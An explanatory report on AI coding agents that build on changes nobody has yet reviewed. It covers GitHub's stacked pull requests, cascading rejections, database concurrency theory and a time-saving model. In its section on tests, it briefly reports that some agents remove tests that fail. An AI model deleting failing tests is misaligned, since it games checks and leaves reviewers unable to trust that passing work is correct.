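# Risks of AI agents building on unreviewed intermediate results

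## What does it mean for agents to build on work nobody has reviewed?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, mostly without a person's help. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. A coding agent, for example, might be told to "let patients book appointments online". It writes the program, runs it, fixes what breaks and submits the result, often within minutes. The person who has to check the result may not get to it until the next morning. Meanwhile, the agent can start the next task, which very often depends on the result of the last one. The agent is then building on work that nobody has reviewed and that a reviewer may still reject.

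Agents that build on unreviewed work are working ahead, which means starting work that depends on an earlier result before anyone has approved that result. Engineers also call this speculation. It happens outside software too. An agent works ahead if it cleans a set of measurements, fits a statistical model to them and drafts a paper about the fit without review in between, and a mistake in the cleaning ends up in the paper. Most of the evidence comes from software teams because they record every change and every review decision. Applying that evidence to agents doing research or office work is an argument by analogy.

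### Changes, reviews and chains

Programmers who share a project normally edit a copy of it (a branch) and then ask to add their edits to the official version, usually called "main". On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, this request is called a pull request. A pull request is the most familiar kind of change, which is a unit of work submitted for review. A reviewer, traditionally a colleague, reads the lines that the change adds and removes (the diff) and approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it. An approved change is then added to main (the merge), and everyone else's work starts from it from then on. The review delay is the time between submission and the reviewer's decision.

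Agents now write a large share of what reviewers read. Rojas (2026) presents GitHub's yearly statistics in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub started as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub can only count the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. About 87% of agents' pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. The supply of reviewers has not kept up. People can't read code any faster than before, but one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, as GitHub notes in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

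Suppose an agent has submitted a change that isn't in main yet, and its next task needs code from that change. The agent could wait. It could add the new work to the same pull request, which would then grow too long for anyone to want to read. Or it could start a new branch from the unapproved one and submit a second change that depends on the first. Repeating this last option creates a chain, which programmers also call a stack. The first change in the chain is the base change, and a change's downstream work is everything that depends on it, directly or through other changes.

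### GitHub's stacked pull requests

Programmers maintained such chains by hand for years, which was tedious because whenever a lower branch changed, they had to update all the branches above it. In 2026 GitHub built the practice into its site, opening the feature to everyone at the end of July (*Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026) and fully releasing it on October 6 (*Stacked pull requests generally available*, 2026).

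GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* describes a stack in which the bottom pull request targets main and each of the others targets the branch of the one below it. The diff for each pull request therefore shows only the changes that layer adds. If the second pull request targeted main directly, its reviewer would see the first one's changes mixed in with its own. Separating the diffs lets different people review different layers at the same time.

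The chain merges into one main branch from the bottom up. Under the rules in GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a layer can merge only if it and every layer beneath it have their required reviews and have passed their required tests. Merging the top layer brings in the entire chain in one operation, while merging a middle layer brings in the ones below and leaves the ones above open. This prevents anyone from merging an approved top layer along with an unapproved base. But the rules restrict only merging, so an agent can still write layers four to ten before anyone has read layer one. GitHub advertises this ability to keep building instead of waiting for a merge.

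GitHub recommends stacks for agent-written code in particular, for two reasons. First, agents tend to produce huge diffs, and GitHub's tutorial *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* warns that reviewers skim huge diffs, miss things, or put off the review until the code no longer fits the rest of the project. Second, stacks suit the way agents already work. An agent finishes a task and then starts another that builds on it, and a stack gives each task its own pull request.

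In a worked example from GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack*, agents finish four layers of code before a reviewer opens the first. The job is to add product search to a shopping assistant, which came to 1,721 changed lines as a single pull request. The work is split into four layers: product data, a search function, a chat that uses the search, and the cards that display the products. Three specialised agents build them in order, and each layer passes its tests before the next one begins. A reviewer then opens the bottom layer, where an automatic review has found two faults. The data agent fixes them, the three layers above have to move onto the corrected version, and all the tests pass when run again. This is a demonstration by the company that sells the feature, so its success is weak evidence. The tutorial is more cautious and tells developers to check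 the bottom layer themselves before they let the agent continue, because a mistake there spreads to every branch above it.

GitHub reports that repositories (code projects) using stacks merged 9% more code than their peers, and that the busiest users saw a 5% improvement in the time to merge. These numbers are hard to interpret because teams that try a new feature early may well have been speeding up already, and the amount of merged code doesn't show whether the code was right or how much other work was discarded. Some reviewers are unhappy with stacks. Sweers (2026), in *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks*, complains about stacks of fifteen changes, each stack bringing fifteen rounds of tests and fifteen reviews, and doubts that anyone has fifteen changes that must be merged one after another. He uses stacks himself, but only as an exception, and would cap them at about five changes.

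### A table, an interface and a page

For the clinic that wants online booking, the agent splits the job into three changes. The first adds a database table that holds the appointments. The second adds an interface, which is code that reads and writes the table so that other programs can look up free times or book one. The third adds the web page where patients pick a time, and the page gets everything it displays through the interface. The agent finishes all three on Monday afternoon, before the reviewer opens the first one on Tuesday.

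Suppose the reviewer rejects the table because the clinic already has a calendar system and shouldn't keep appointments in two places. The interface now depends on a table that will never exist, so it is useless as it stands, even if its code is flawless. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, closing a pull request partway up a stack blocks every one above it from merging. Layers merge only from the bottom up, so rejecting the base change blocks the whole stack. To continue, someone has to take the stack apart and build a new one. Some of the work may be reusable. The page only needs a list of free times, so it could stay nearly as it is if a new interface delivers the list in the same format. This is a rejection cascade, in which downstream work is wasted or has to be redone because a reviewer rejected something it was built on. Rejecting the page would not have affected the table or the interface,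 because neither depends on it.

A reviewer may instead accept the idea of the table but ask for a revision. Suppose the agent recorded appointment times without a time zone, and the clinic has a second site across a time-zone border. The agent corrects the table, but the interface and the page are still built on the old version. GitHub blocks the merge until someone rebases the stack, which means replaying the higher changes in order on top of the corrected base. Software does most of this automatically and stops when two changes conflict in the same lines. But because a rebase works on text, it can finish without a conflict and leave an interface that still treats every time as local. GitHub's tutorial accounts for this by telling the developer to have the agent check, after the rebase, that the higher layers still work with the fix.

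The reviewer might instead miss the time zones and approve the table. The other two layers may not reveal the mistake, because the agent wrote the interface, the page and probably their tests on the same assumption. The tests pass, the reviewers of those layers see code that fits the table, and all three changes merge. Most patients notice nothing, but some at the second site arrive an hour late. By then the table holds real appointments with ambiguous times, and other people's code may be using it. A repair that would have taken a minute on Tuesday now involves correcting data, working with other teams and making phone calls.

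### Tests, models and people

Work that nobody has reviewed may still have been checked automatically. The clinic's table has probably been through one or two such checks by the time the reviewer opens it. How reassuring that is depends on the kind of check.

An automatic test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. GitHub can run a project's tests on every layer of a stack, so a break in layer three shows up even while layer one is waiting for review. Tests are quick and take little effort to run, but they cover only what their writer thought of, and the writer is now often the agent. Some agents also remove tests that fail. GitHub warns reviewers that code can compile, pass every test and still be wrong, for instance because a permission check is missing on a path that no test exercises.

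A second model can also do the checking. (Engineers call any automatic check of an intermediate result a verifier, whether it is a test, a proof checker or another model.) A model can read code that nobody wrote a test for and compare it with what the project asked for. GitHub says its own reviewing model, Copilot code review, usually responds in under 30 seconds. GitHub also reports, in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, after growing tenfold in less than a year. Copilot offers something to act on in 71% of its reviews and leaves no comment in the other 29%. Code that gets no comment may still have faults, and GitHub gives no miss rate alongside these figures.

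The one-in-five figure, from early 2026, refers to agents as reviewers, whereas the 40% above refers to agents as authors. Agents can fill both roles in the same pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to bot-written changes, including those from Copilot's own coding agent.

A person's approval is different because it brings in knowledge the code doesn't contain, such as what went wrong last year and which constraints nobody wrote down. It also carries authority. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count one from the person who asked Copilot to make the change, so somebody else has to approve it. By default, Copilot's own reviews are only comments and don't count either. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), projects have been able since September 2026 to turn on a setting that makes the model's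 approval count. If a project requires only one approval and has this setting on, a change could reach main without any person having read it. Everywhere else, a change that has passed its tests and drawn no comment from a model is still waiting for a person's decision, and anything an agent builds on it in the meantime relies on an approval that may not come.

### The gain and the four risks

Building on unreviewed work can save time, because the next task doesn't have to wait for the review. It also carries four risks. A reviewer may reject an early change, and the work that depends on it is lost. An early error may go unnoticed and spread into everything built on it. The changes may become so entangled that nobody can remove or repair one without disturbing the others. And the more finished work depends on an unreviewed change, the more awkward it becomes to reject, which puts pressure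 on the reviewer to approve it.

The last two already worry people who work with agents. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a week on her team at Google when she tried to split an enormous pull request that had already been written. The first piece couldn't merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone, while a fourth was already approved. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. She also saw developers start to click "Approve" by reflex, but mostly when an agent asked permission for a small step, such as a single line or a tool call. It's unclear whether people also approve whole changes by reflex.

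## What does database research say about relying on uncommitted changes?

Database engineers worked out decades ago how far one piece of work may rely on another that might still be cancelled. The problem arises because a busy database handles many requests at once, several of which need the same data, and some fail halfway. The rules are exact because a database can record every read and write. They apply to agents only by analogy, which works better in some places than others.

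### Transactions, commits and aborts

A database groups reads and writes into transactions, each of which must take effect completely or not at all. When a patient books the ten o'clock appointment at a clinic, a transaction reads the slot, finds it free, marks it as taken and adds the patient's name. It then commits, which makes its changes permanent. If the system crashes after marking the slot but before adding the name, the transaction aborts and the database restores the old values, so the slot is free again.

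Problems start when transactions overlap. If two patients try to book the same slot at the same moment, both transactions may read the slot as free and write a name into it, so the second name replaces the first. Traditionally, the first transaction to reach the slot locks it, and the other waits until the first has finished. The aim is serializability, which means the result is one the transactions could have produced by running one after another in some order.

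Locks slow transactions down because they have to wait for records that many of them need. Sometimes two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs. Neither can continue (a deadlock), so the database has to abort one of them.

### Optimistic concurrency control

*On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposes doing without locks, arguing that a lock is often necessary only in the worst case. For example, if two processes run transactions at the same rate, and each transaction uses one of n equally popular records, a lock is needed only about once in n transactions. The paper's three-phase method lets every transaction run as if it were alone and checks for collisions at the end.

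In the read phase, the transaction reads the shared data it needs. The first time it writes to a record, it makes a copy that no other transaction can see and writes to that copy instead. Its later writes to the record go to the same copy.

The validation phase begins when the transaction has finished its work. In the simplest version, the database compares the records the transaction read with those that other transactions have written and committed since it started. If the two sets overlap, the transaction may have used outdated information, so the database discards the private copies and restarts the transaction.

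If there is no overlap, the write phase replaces the originals with the private copies. This is fast because the database only has to swap the addresses of the two versions.

In the clinic's case, both bookings read the slot as free, and each writes a name into its own private copy. The first to finish passes validation and commits. The second fails validation because it read a slot that the first has since changed. It restarts and finds the slot taken, and the clinic can offer the patient another time.

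The method saves time if conflicts are rare and retries take little work. Kung and Robinson worked out an example with an index of 10,000 bottom-level pages and a smaller set of pages above them that direct searches to the right one. An insertion normally changes one bottom page. It changes a higher page only if the bottom page is full, which has a probability of one in 100 under their assumptions. The chance that one insertion forces a simultaneous one to restart is then below seven in 10,000.

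Long transactions are more likely to fail validation because more of the data they have read can change before they finish. A transaction could in principle fail repeatedly. In that case, Kung and Robinson propose locking the whole database until the transaction finishes.

In Kung and Robinson's optimistic concurrency control, no other transaction can use a transaction's writes until it has passed validation. A transaction that fails validation restarts alone, so an abort can't cascade. The closest match in software is a group of agents that each start from main, work on separate branches and check for conflicts when they merge. Working ahead of review is similar in that the agent carries on in the hope that nothing goes wrong. But an agent that starts a branch from an unapproved change does what the scheme rules out, because it uses the equivalent of another transaction's private copy before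 validation.

### When redoing work beats waiting

Early studies disagreed about whether restarting was better than waiting. Agrawal, Carey and Livny (1987), in *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling*, traced the disagreement to different assumptions about hardware. They simulated a database under three policies. Under blocking, a transaction that needs a locked record waits for it. Under immediate restart, it aborts, pauses and starts over. Under the optimistic policy, a transaction runs to the end and restarts if it fails validation.

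With one processor and two disks, blocking completed the most transactions, because restarts used disk time that other transactions needed. Blocking also did best with five and ten times the hardware, but the optimistic policy was slightly ahead with 25 times. At their best, the optimistic policy kept the disks busy 81% of the time and blocking kept them busy 34% of the time, but under both policies the disks spent only 30% of their time on transactions that completed. The optimistic policy wasted about half of the disks' capacity, which did no harm because nothing else needed it.

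Pauses for human thought had a similar effect even on the small system. Each transaction read some data, waited while a user looked at the screen, and then wrote its changes, using about half a second of processor and disk time. Blocking performed better when the pause lasted one second, and the optimistic policy performed better when it lasted five or ten. During the longer pauses, the hardware had enough spare time to rerun the restarted transactions.

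A review delay is a much longer pause of this kind, which favours carrying on. But the result depends on the repeated work using resources that would otherwise sit idle. An agent's computing time may fit that description, but a reviewer's time rarely does, and every redone change needs another review. Agrawal and colleagues also found that too much work in progress slows everything down. On the small system, the optimistic policy did best with about ten transactions running at once. Beyond that, a growing share of disk time went to work the database later discarded.

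### Three rules for uncommitted data

A dirty read occurs when a transaction reads a value that another transaction has written but not yet committed. Weikum and Vossen's textbook *Transactional Information Systems* (2002) defines several rules for handling dirty reads and aborts. In its notation, w1(x) means that transaction T1 writes the record x, r2(x) that T2 reads it, c1 that T1 commits, and a1 that T1 aborts. A sequence of such steps is called a schedule.

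A schedule is recoverable if every transaction commits only after all the transactions it has read from have committed. If transaction T2 reads an uncommitted value from transaction T1, T2 may use it and do all its work, but it can't commit until T1 has.

A schedule avoids cascading aborts if transactions read only committed data, apart from values they wrote themselves. If transaction T2 reads a value x written by transaction T1, T1 must commit before the read. T2 therefore can't start the work that depends on x until T1 has committed.

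A schedule is strict if, after a transaction writes a record, no other transaction reads or overwrites that record until the first one commits or aborts. In one of Weikum and Vossen's examples, a record x starts at 1. T1 changes it to 2, T2 overwrites that with 3 without reading it, and then T2 commits and T1 aborts. No other transaction has to abort, because none read T1's uncommitted value. But the easiest way to undo T1 is to restore x to 1, the value T1 found, which would erase T2's committed 3.

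Every strict schedule avoids cascading aborts, and every schedule that avoids cascading aborts is recoverable. Weikum and Vossen consider strictness the most practical of these rules. However, it makes transactions wait longer. The table applies the rules to four short schedules and gives a rough counterpart in review for each.

| Schedule | Recoverable | Avoids cascading aborts | Strict | Counterpart in review |
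|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1(x) r2(x) c2 a1 | No | No | No | The clinic's interface merges first, and then the reviewer rejects the table it depends on |
| w1(x) r2(x) c1 c2 | Yes | No | No | The agent builds the interface on the unapproved table, and the two merge in order |
| w1(x) w2(x) c2 a1 | Yes | Yes | No | Two agents share a folder, and one replaces a file whose earlier version is still under review |
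| w1(x) c1 r2(x) c2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent waits for approval of the table before it starts the interface |

GitHub's stacks follow the recoverable pattern, since they merge only from the bottom up, but they don't avoid cascades.

### A cascade in three steps

Suppose the clinic's database holds three numbers. The length of an appointment, x, is 15 minutes. The number of appointments in a four-hour morning, y, is 16. The number in five mornings, z, is 80. T1 changes the length to 20 minutes. T2 reads the new length and sets y to 12. T3 reads the new y and sets z to 60. Then T1 aborts:

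w1(x) r2(x) w2(y) r3(y) w3(z) a1

The database restores x to 15. T2 calculated y from a 20-minute appointment that no longer exists, so T2 must also abort, and y goes back to 16. T3 never read x, but it read T2's y, so T3 aborts and z goes back to 80. The full schedule ends with a1 a2 a3. UNSW's lecture notes *Schedule Properties* (2021) contain a similar cascade, in which an abort reaches a transaction that shares no data with the one that failed. If T2 had aborted instead of T1, T3 would still have been lost, but T1 could have committed.

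If T3 had already committed when T1 aborted, the database would have to either leave z at 60, a value based on a change that never took effect, or cancel T3 and break the guarantee that committed work is permanent. Recoverability prevents this by letting T3 commit only after T2, and T2 only after T1. The clinic's table, interface and page form the same kind of chain. If the page is already live when the reviewer rejects the table, the clinic has to take the page down or keep a table it didn't want.

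A database can enforce this order with a counter. In the design in *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases* (2012), a transaction that reads uncommitted data takes on a commit dependency, so it may commit only if the transaction that wrote the data does. Each transaction counts its outstanding dependencies and can commit once the count is zero. It also keeps a list of the transactions that depend on it. When it commits, it lowers their counters, and if it aborts, they must abort too. A transaction therefore waits once at the end instead of several times along the way, and it doesn't wait at all if the earlier transactions have finished by then. Letting agents work ahead of review is meant to save time in the same way.

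### Bamboo

Databases usually avoid cascading aborts by not allowing dirty reads. In *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (2021), Guo, Wu, Yan and colleagues built a system called Bamboo that deliberately allows dirty reads. It is meant for hotspots, the few records that a large share of transactions need, such as a shop's running sales total. Under ordinary locking, a transaction that updates the total in its first step normally keeps it locked until its last step. Other transactions that need the total must wait until then, although the update took only a moment.

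Bamboo lets a transaction release its lock on a record as soon as it has finished with that record. Say T1 updates the sales total. T1 then moves to a "retired" list attached to the record, and T2 can lock the record and read T1's uncommitted value. T2's counter goes up by one because T1 is ahead of it on the list. T2 can continue its other work but can't commit until T1 has committed and left the list. If T1 aborts after writing the record, Bamboo aborts every transaction behind it on the list, and the aborts spread through any other records those transactions have changed. If T1 had only read the record, its abort would affect no other transaction.

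Guo and colleagues found that under heavy competition, one abort can force every other running transaction to abort. They still expected releasing locks early to help in most cases. Much of the work lost in a cascade is done in time the transaction would otherwise have spent waiting for a lock. The failed attempt also leaves useful data in the processor's cache, which makes the second attempt faster.

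They also estimated when Bamboo's gain exceeds its loss. If N transactions run at once and each requests K locks from a database of D records, the probability that a transaction meets a conflict is about NK²/(2D). Under ordinary locking, a conflict delays the transaction by about half of its running time on average. Under Bamboo, the transaction waits for only one access, or 1/(K + 1) of its running time. Bamboo therefore saves about 1/2 − 1/(K + 1) of the running time per conflict.

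The extra cost comes from cascades, which in this model start with deadlocks. The probability of a deadlock is about NK⁴/(4D²) per transaction, and any of the N transactions might be the one that starts the cascade. Even if every transaction caught in a cascade loses all its work, Bamboo comes out ahead when:

1/2 − 1/(K + 1) > N²K⁴/(4D²)

With 32 transactions, 16 requests each and 100 million records, the left side is 0.44 and the right side is less than two billionths. With only 5,000 records, the right side rises to 0.67 and the model no longer guarantees a gain. The model also assumes that requests are spread evenly over the records, which isn't true when there is a hotspot, so the experiments are better evidence.

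The largest speedup, 19 times, comes from an artificial test with long transactions and one hotspot at the beginning. The single hotspot caused no cascading aborts, so the test measured the benefit of early release without its main drawback. When Guo and colleagues added a second hotspot, cascading aborts appeared and the largest speedup fell to three times. With ten operations between the two hotspots, Bamboo was 37% faster than ordinary locking even though its abort rate was 72% higher.

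On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's orders and payments, Bamboo was up to four times as fast as the best alternative when each step was sent over a network, and up to twice as fast when the database had the whole transaction in advance. In a different benchmark, with little competition for the same records, it was about 10% slower than ordinary locking because there was little waiting to avoid and tracking dependencies took time.

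TPC-C is the benchmark most similar to review because it includes deliberate cancellations. One percent of new orders abort by design, and half of the transactions were new orders, so about one transaction in 200 was cancelled this way. A reviewer who rejects one change in ten cancels work twenty times as often. Bamboo's results on TPC-C therefore provide little evidence about chains of changes that reviewers often reject.

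Bamboo also normally keeps the lock on records that a transaction writes in the last 15% of its accesses, since other transactions would gain little from reading those values early and could still be aborted in a cascade. A similar rule seems useful for review, because an agent gains little by working ahead when the reviewer is about to finish.

Newer systems haven't eliminated cascading rollbacks. *TXSQL* (2025) describes Bamboo as the state of the art among locking methods for hotspots, but says that transactions with several hotspots often end in deadlocks and cascading rollbacks. *Brook-2PL* (2025) makes a similar criticism and mentions the overhead of tracking dirty reads. The system in *Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention* (2026) lets transactions read either the last committed version or a newer, uncommitted one. Transactions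 that use the uncommitted version still have to abort if its writer does.

### How far approval resembles a commit

Events happen in much the same order in a database and in review. A change is like a transaction, merging it after approval is like a commit, and rejecting it is like an abort. Building on an unapproved change is a dirty read. We can therefore use the database definitions to identify which downstream work is at risk when a reviewer rejects something, but they are less useful for estimating how often that happens or how much harm it does.

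A reviewer checks whether a change is any good, which database validation takes for granted. Kung and Robinson assume that each transaction would be correct if it ran alone, so validation only has to detect interference from other transactions. A booking may fail validation only because of when it ran, and the same program can succeed on the next attempt. A rejected table would be just as unsuitable if the agent submitted it again. A rejected change is more like a transaction that a user cancels than one that fails validation.

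Reviewers can also ask for a revision, which has no good equivalent in databases. The closest is a transaction that changes a record again after others have read its first version. Bamboo and the 2026 system both abort every transaction that read the first version. In the clinic example, this rule would discard the interface and the page as soon as the agent added time zones to the table. A rebase keeps both, but someone then has to find the parts that still treat every time as local. Databases avoid that problem by rerunning the aborted transactions with the new value.

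Retries also take much more work in review. In the 1987 simulations, rerunning a transaction took about half a second of processor and disk time and gave nobody anything more to read. A rejected change may need hours of new work, and the agent's second attempt may differ from the first in ways that require a reviewer to read it from the beginning. The strongest argument for Bamboo is also weaker here, because a transaction waiting for a lock can't do anything else, while an agent waiting for a review can often take on an unrelated task. The work it might lose by building on the unapproved change then has to be weighed against that task rather than idle time.

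A database can also identify dependencies more accurately than a stack of pull requests, because it can track every read. The stack only records which branch was built on which. The clinic's page might be built on a change it doesn't use, and another agent might copy an idea from the unapproved table into a separate branch, where nothing records the connection. Databases can miss dependencies too when people carry the information. If a receptionist sees an uncommitted number and types it into another form, the database has no record that the second entry depends on the first. A database can't take back an email either, so someone has to send a correction.

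Approval is also a weaker guarantee than a commit. A committed transaction stays committed and the database treats its result as correct, but an approved change may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. The schedule w1(x) r2(x) c1 c2 is recoverable even if the value of x is wrong, so following the rules for commits doesn't stop an error from spreading through approved work.

Researchers recognised decades ago that ordinary transactions don't suit software development very well. Barghouti and Kaiser observed in *Concurrency Control in Advanced Database Applications* that the work is long and interactive, and that people need to cooperate in ways that serializability doesn't allow. In *Split-Transactions for Open-Ended Activities*, Pu and Kaiser proposed letting a long transaction commit the data that will no longer change while the rest stays open. A reviewer could similarly approve the clinic's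 patient and doctor columns while the time column is still under discussion. The agent could then build on the approved columns without risking a cascade.

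## How much time does working ahead of review save?

Working ahead saves time because the reviewer can check several changes in the same session instead of one after another. Suppose the reviewer of the clinic's three changes looks at new work every morning. An agent that waits for each approval submits the table on Monday, the interface on Tuesday and the page on Wednesday, and patients can book online on Thursday. An agent that works ahead does the same work but submits all three on Monday. If the reviewer approves them, patients can book on Tuesday, two days earlier.

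### A timeline model

A simple model, developed for this report, estimates the time saved. An agent must produce a chain of n changes. Each change takes w hours to write, receives a verdict r hours after submission, and passes with probability p. If a change fails, the agent writes it again and resubmits it.

Suppose the agent waits for every verdict. One attempt at a change takes w + r hours, and a change needs 1/p attempts on average (about 1.11 if p is 0.9). The whole chain takes:

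n(w + r)/p

Now suppose the agent works ahead. If every change passes, it writes for nw hours without a break and gets the last verdict r hours later. If a change fails, the agent goes back and redoes that change and everything after it, which costs the w + r hours since it began the failed attempt. Each change fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it passes, so the chain takes:

nw + r + n(w + r)(1 − p)/p

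In one example, an agent makes ten changes of one hour each, with a review delay of eight hours and a 90% chance of approval. On average, waiting for each approval before starting the next change takes 10 × 9/0.9 = 100 hours, while working ahead takes 10 + 8 + 10 × 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 28 hours.

Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves (n − 1)r, which is 72 hours here. The chance of approval drops out because a rejection delays the chain by w + r hours under both policies. The agent has to start the rejected change again whether it sat idle or wrote eight more changes while waiting for the verdict. The whole gain comes from approvals. A waiting agent loses r hours on each approval, while an agent that works ahead loses that time only at the end of the chain, when it has nothing left to write.

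The saving does shrink as a share of the total when reviewers reject more:

| Chance of approval | Waiting (hours) | Working ahead (hours) | Saved (hours) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 18 | 72 | 80% |
| 90% | 100 | 28 | 72 | 72% |
| 65% | 138 | 66 | 72 | 52% |
| 50% | 180 | 108 | 72 | 40% |
| 33% | 273 | 201 | 72 | 26% |

These figures are the hours until the chain is finished. They don't include the work the agent throws away, which grows with every rejection. They also don't measure an agent's total output, because an agent with unrelated tasks can do those while it waits.

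The model assumes that verdicts are independent, so one rejection makes the next neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful, because an agent that has misunderstood what the clinic needs may repeat the mistake in all three changes, while a reviewer's comments should improve a second attempt. The model also assumes that the agent redoes everything from the rejected change onwards. If the agent can keep some of the later work, as it might with the clinic's page, working ahead can save more than (n − 1)r.

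The assumption that most favors working ahead is that the review delay stays the same however many changes the agent submits. But an agent that works ahead sends the reviewer a change every hour instead of every nine hours. If this lengthens the delay, the saving shrinks, and the chance of approval matters after all, because every failed attempt adds one of the longer delays. In the example, working ahead stays faster until its delay grows from eight hours to about 42. If reviewers approve only half of the changes, the limit is about 14 and a half hours. And if one reviewer needs an hour to read each change, ten changes take at least ten hours, no matter how fast the agent writes.

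### How long reviewers take

The saving depends mainly on the review delay, and published measurements of it disagree about whether agents' changes wait longer than people's.

LinearB, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports the longest delays. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams and gives times at the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of pull requests exceed. By that measure, pull requests from agents waited 1,055 minutes (about 17 and a half hours) before anyone started reviewing them. The wait was 496 minutes for pull requests that developers wrote with AI help and 201 minutes for those written without it. The time from the start of review to the merge was 382, 194 and 252 minutes respectively.

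The figures in minutes are safer to quote than the ratios that circulate with them, because LinearB's report and the web page for it conflict. The report says that agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times as long as unassisted ones, which fits its figures. The web page gives 4.6 times and adds that reviewers get through AI pull requests twice as fast once they start, but in the report, agents' pull requests take the longest to review.

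Academic studies of public code, by contrast, find that agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge was lower for agents' pull requests in every month observed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found faster merges on average for every agent it examined. The gap is widest in *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), which compared pull requests meant to make programs run faster. The median time to merge was less than two minutes (0.03 hours) for agents and 2.65 hours for people.

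Many of the changes that coding agents submit seem to be merged without anyone trying to read them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge, but this isn't a clean measure of how long people take, since the comment could come from a bot or from the pull request's own author.

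Projects also seem to choose which agent-written changes to review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed did so for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the unreviewed share was 8% to 14% for every type of change.

The academic studies measure time to merge, which covers only merged changes and includes those that nobody reviewed. LinearB measures how long a change waits for a reviewer, and counts only changes that a reviewer eventually opens. Its data also comes from companies, while the academic studies use public projects. For a chain of changes that are all reviewed, 2.2 hours is a plausible low value for the wait per change. With ten changes, working ahead would save about 20 hours. If every change waited the 17 and a half hours in LinearB's report, it would save more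 than six days. If every change merged within six minutes, it would save less than an hour, but nobody would be reviewing the changes.

Another vendor's data cast doubt on the assumption that the review delay stays constant. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) follows 22,000 developers over two years and compares each team's two quarters of lightest AI use with its two heaviest. The median wait for a first review rose by 157%, and the median time in review rose by 442%. The average pull request also grew by 51%, giving reviewers more to read. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, so the figures mostly describe developers who use AI tools. The comparison doesn't establish that AI use caused the delays, and it doesn't report chains separately. But if working ahead lengthened the wait by the same 157%, the delay in the running example would grow from eight hours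 to about 20 and a half. The chain would then take 54 hours instead of 28, still well below the 100 hours it takes when the agent waits for review.

Estimates of p vary just as much. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that projects merged 65.0% of agents' bug fixes. For performance changes, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* found merge rates of 57% for agents and 65% for people. LinearB reports that teams merged 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. These rates only approximate the chance that a reviewer approves a first attempt, because some pull requests merge after several revisions and others fail without a reviewer ever deciding on them. LinearB suspects that many AI pull requests go stale because they have no human owner to push for a decision. The model doesn't cover this case, in which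 an unreviewed base change holds up the chain indefinitely, whether or not the agent worked ahead.

### Sherlock

The clearest experiment on agents that continue before a check has finished is in *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), where the checkers are also models. The system handles tasks that a model splits into steps, such as searching for information, running a calculation and writing up the answer. Some steps get a verifier, such as a larger model that criticises and revises the output, or two models that debate the answer. Verifiers improve accuracy but are slow. In the worst case, a single check made a step take almost 29 times as long.

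Ro and colleagues noticed that much of this waiting was unnecessary. For instructions, code and mathematics, most verifiers returned the original output at least 60% to 80% of the time. For tool-calling tasks, the rate was as low as 10% with some verifiers.

Sherlock therefore starts the dependent steps as soon as a step finishes, while a verifier checks that step's output in the background. If the verifier confirms the output, Sherlock keeps the later results. If the verifier changes it, Sherlock may discard everything that used the old version and rerun the later steps with the corrected output.

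The verifier's running time limits how far Sherlock can get ahead. A later step qualifies only if it and the steps leading to it can finish before the verifier does. If the verifier needs ten seconds and each later step takes four, Sherlock can run two of them early, since a third would finish after twelve seconds. When several steps run in parallel, only the slowest one counts. The user can also set a budget for the work Sherlock is likely to waste, which Ro and colleagues calculate as:

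expected waste = (1 − m) × (cost of running and checking the steps started early)

The match rate, m, is the probability that the verifier agrees with the original output. If m is 0.8 and each of two early steps costs three cents, including its own check, the expected waste is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 cents.

Sherlock can sometimes keep later results after a verifier revises an earlier one. The verifier may only have reworded a sentence, so the later steps would probably come out the same. For instruction-following and tool tasks, Sherlock compares the two versions with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and keeps the later results if the score is high enough. The comparison takes less than 0.05 seconds, while using another model would take two or three. But for code and mathematics, none of the similarity scores that Ro and colleagues tried was better than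 chance at recognising equivalent answers, so Sherlock discards all the dependent work when a verifier revises one of those outputs. Similarly, software teams can't tell from the text of a correction whether the changes built on it still work after a rebase.

Running ahead instead of waiting for each verifier cut the mean time to a fully verified result by 21.9% on CoTCollection (instruction-following tasks), 30.6% on OMEGA (mathematics), and 48.7% on LiveCodeBench (programming). The slowest cases on OMEGA improved much less, with the 99th percentile time falling by only 5.5%. Some of the waiting is also unavoidable, because Sherlock gives the final step priority when it assigns verifiers, and no later steps remain to run during that check.

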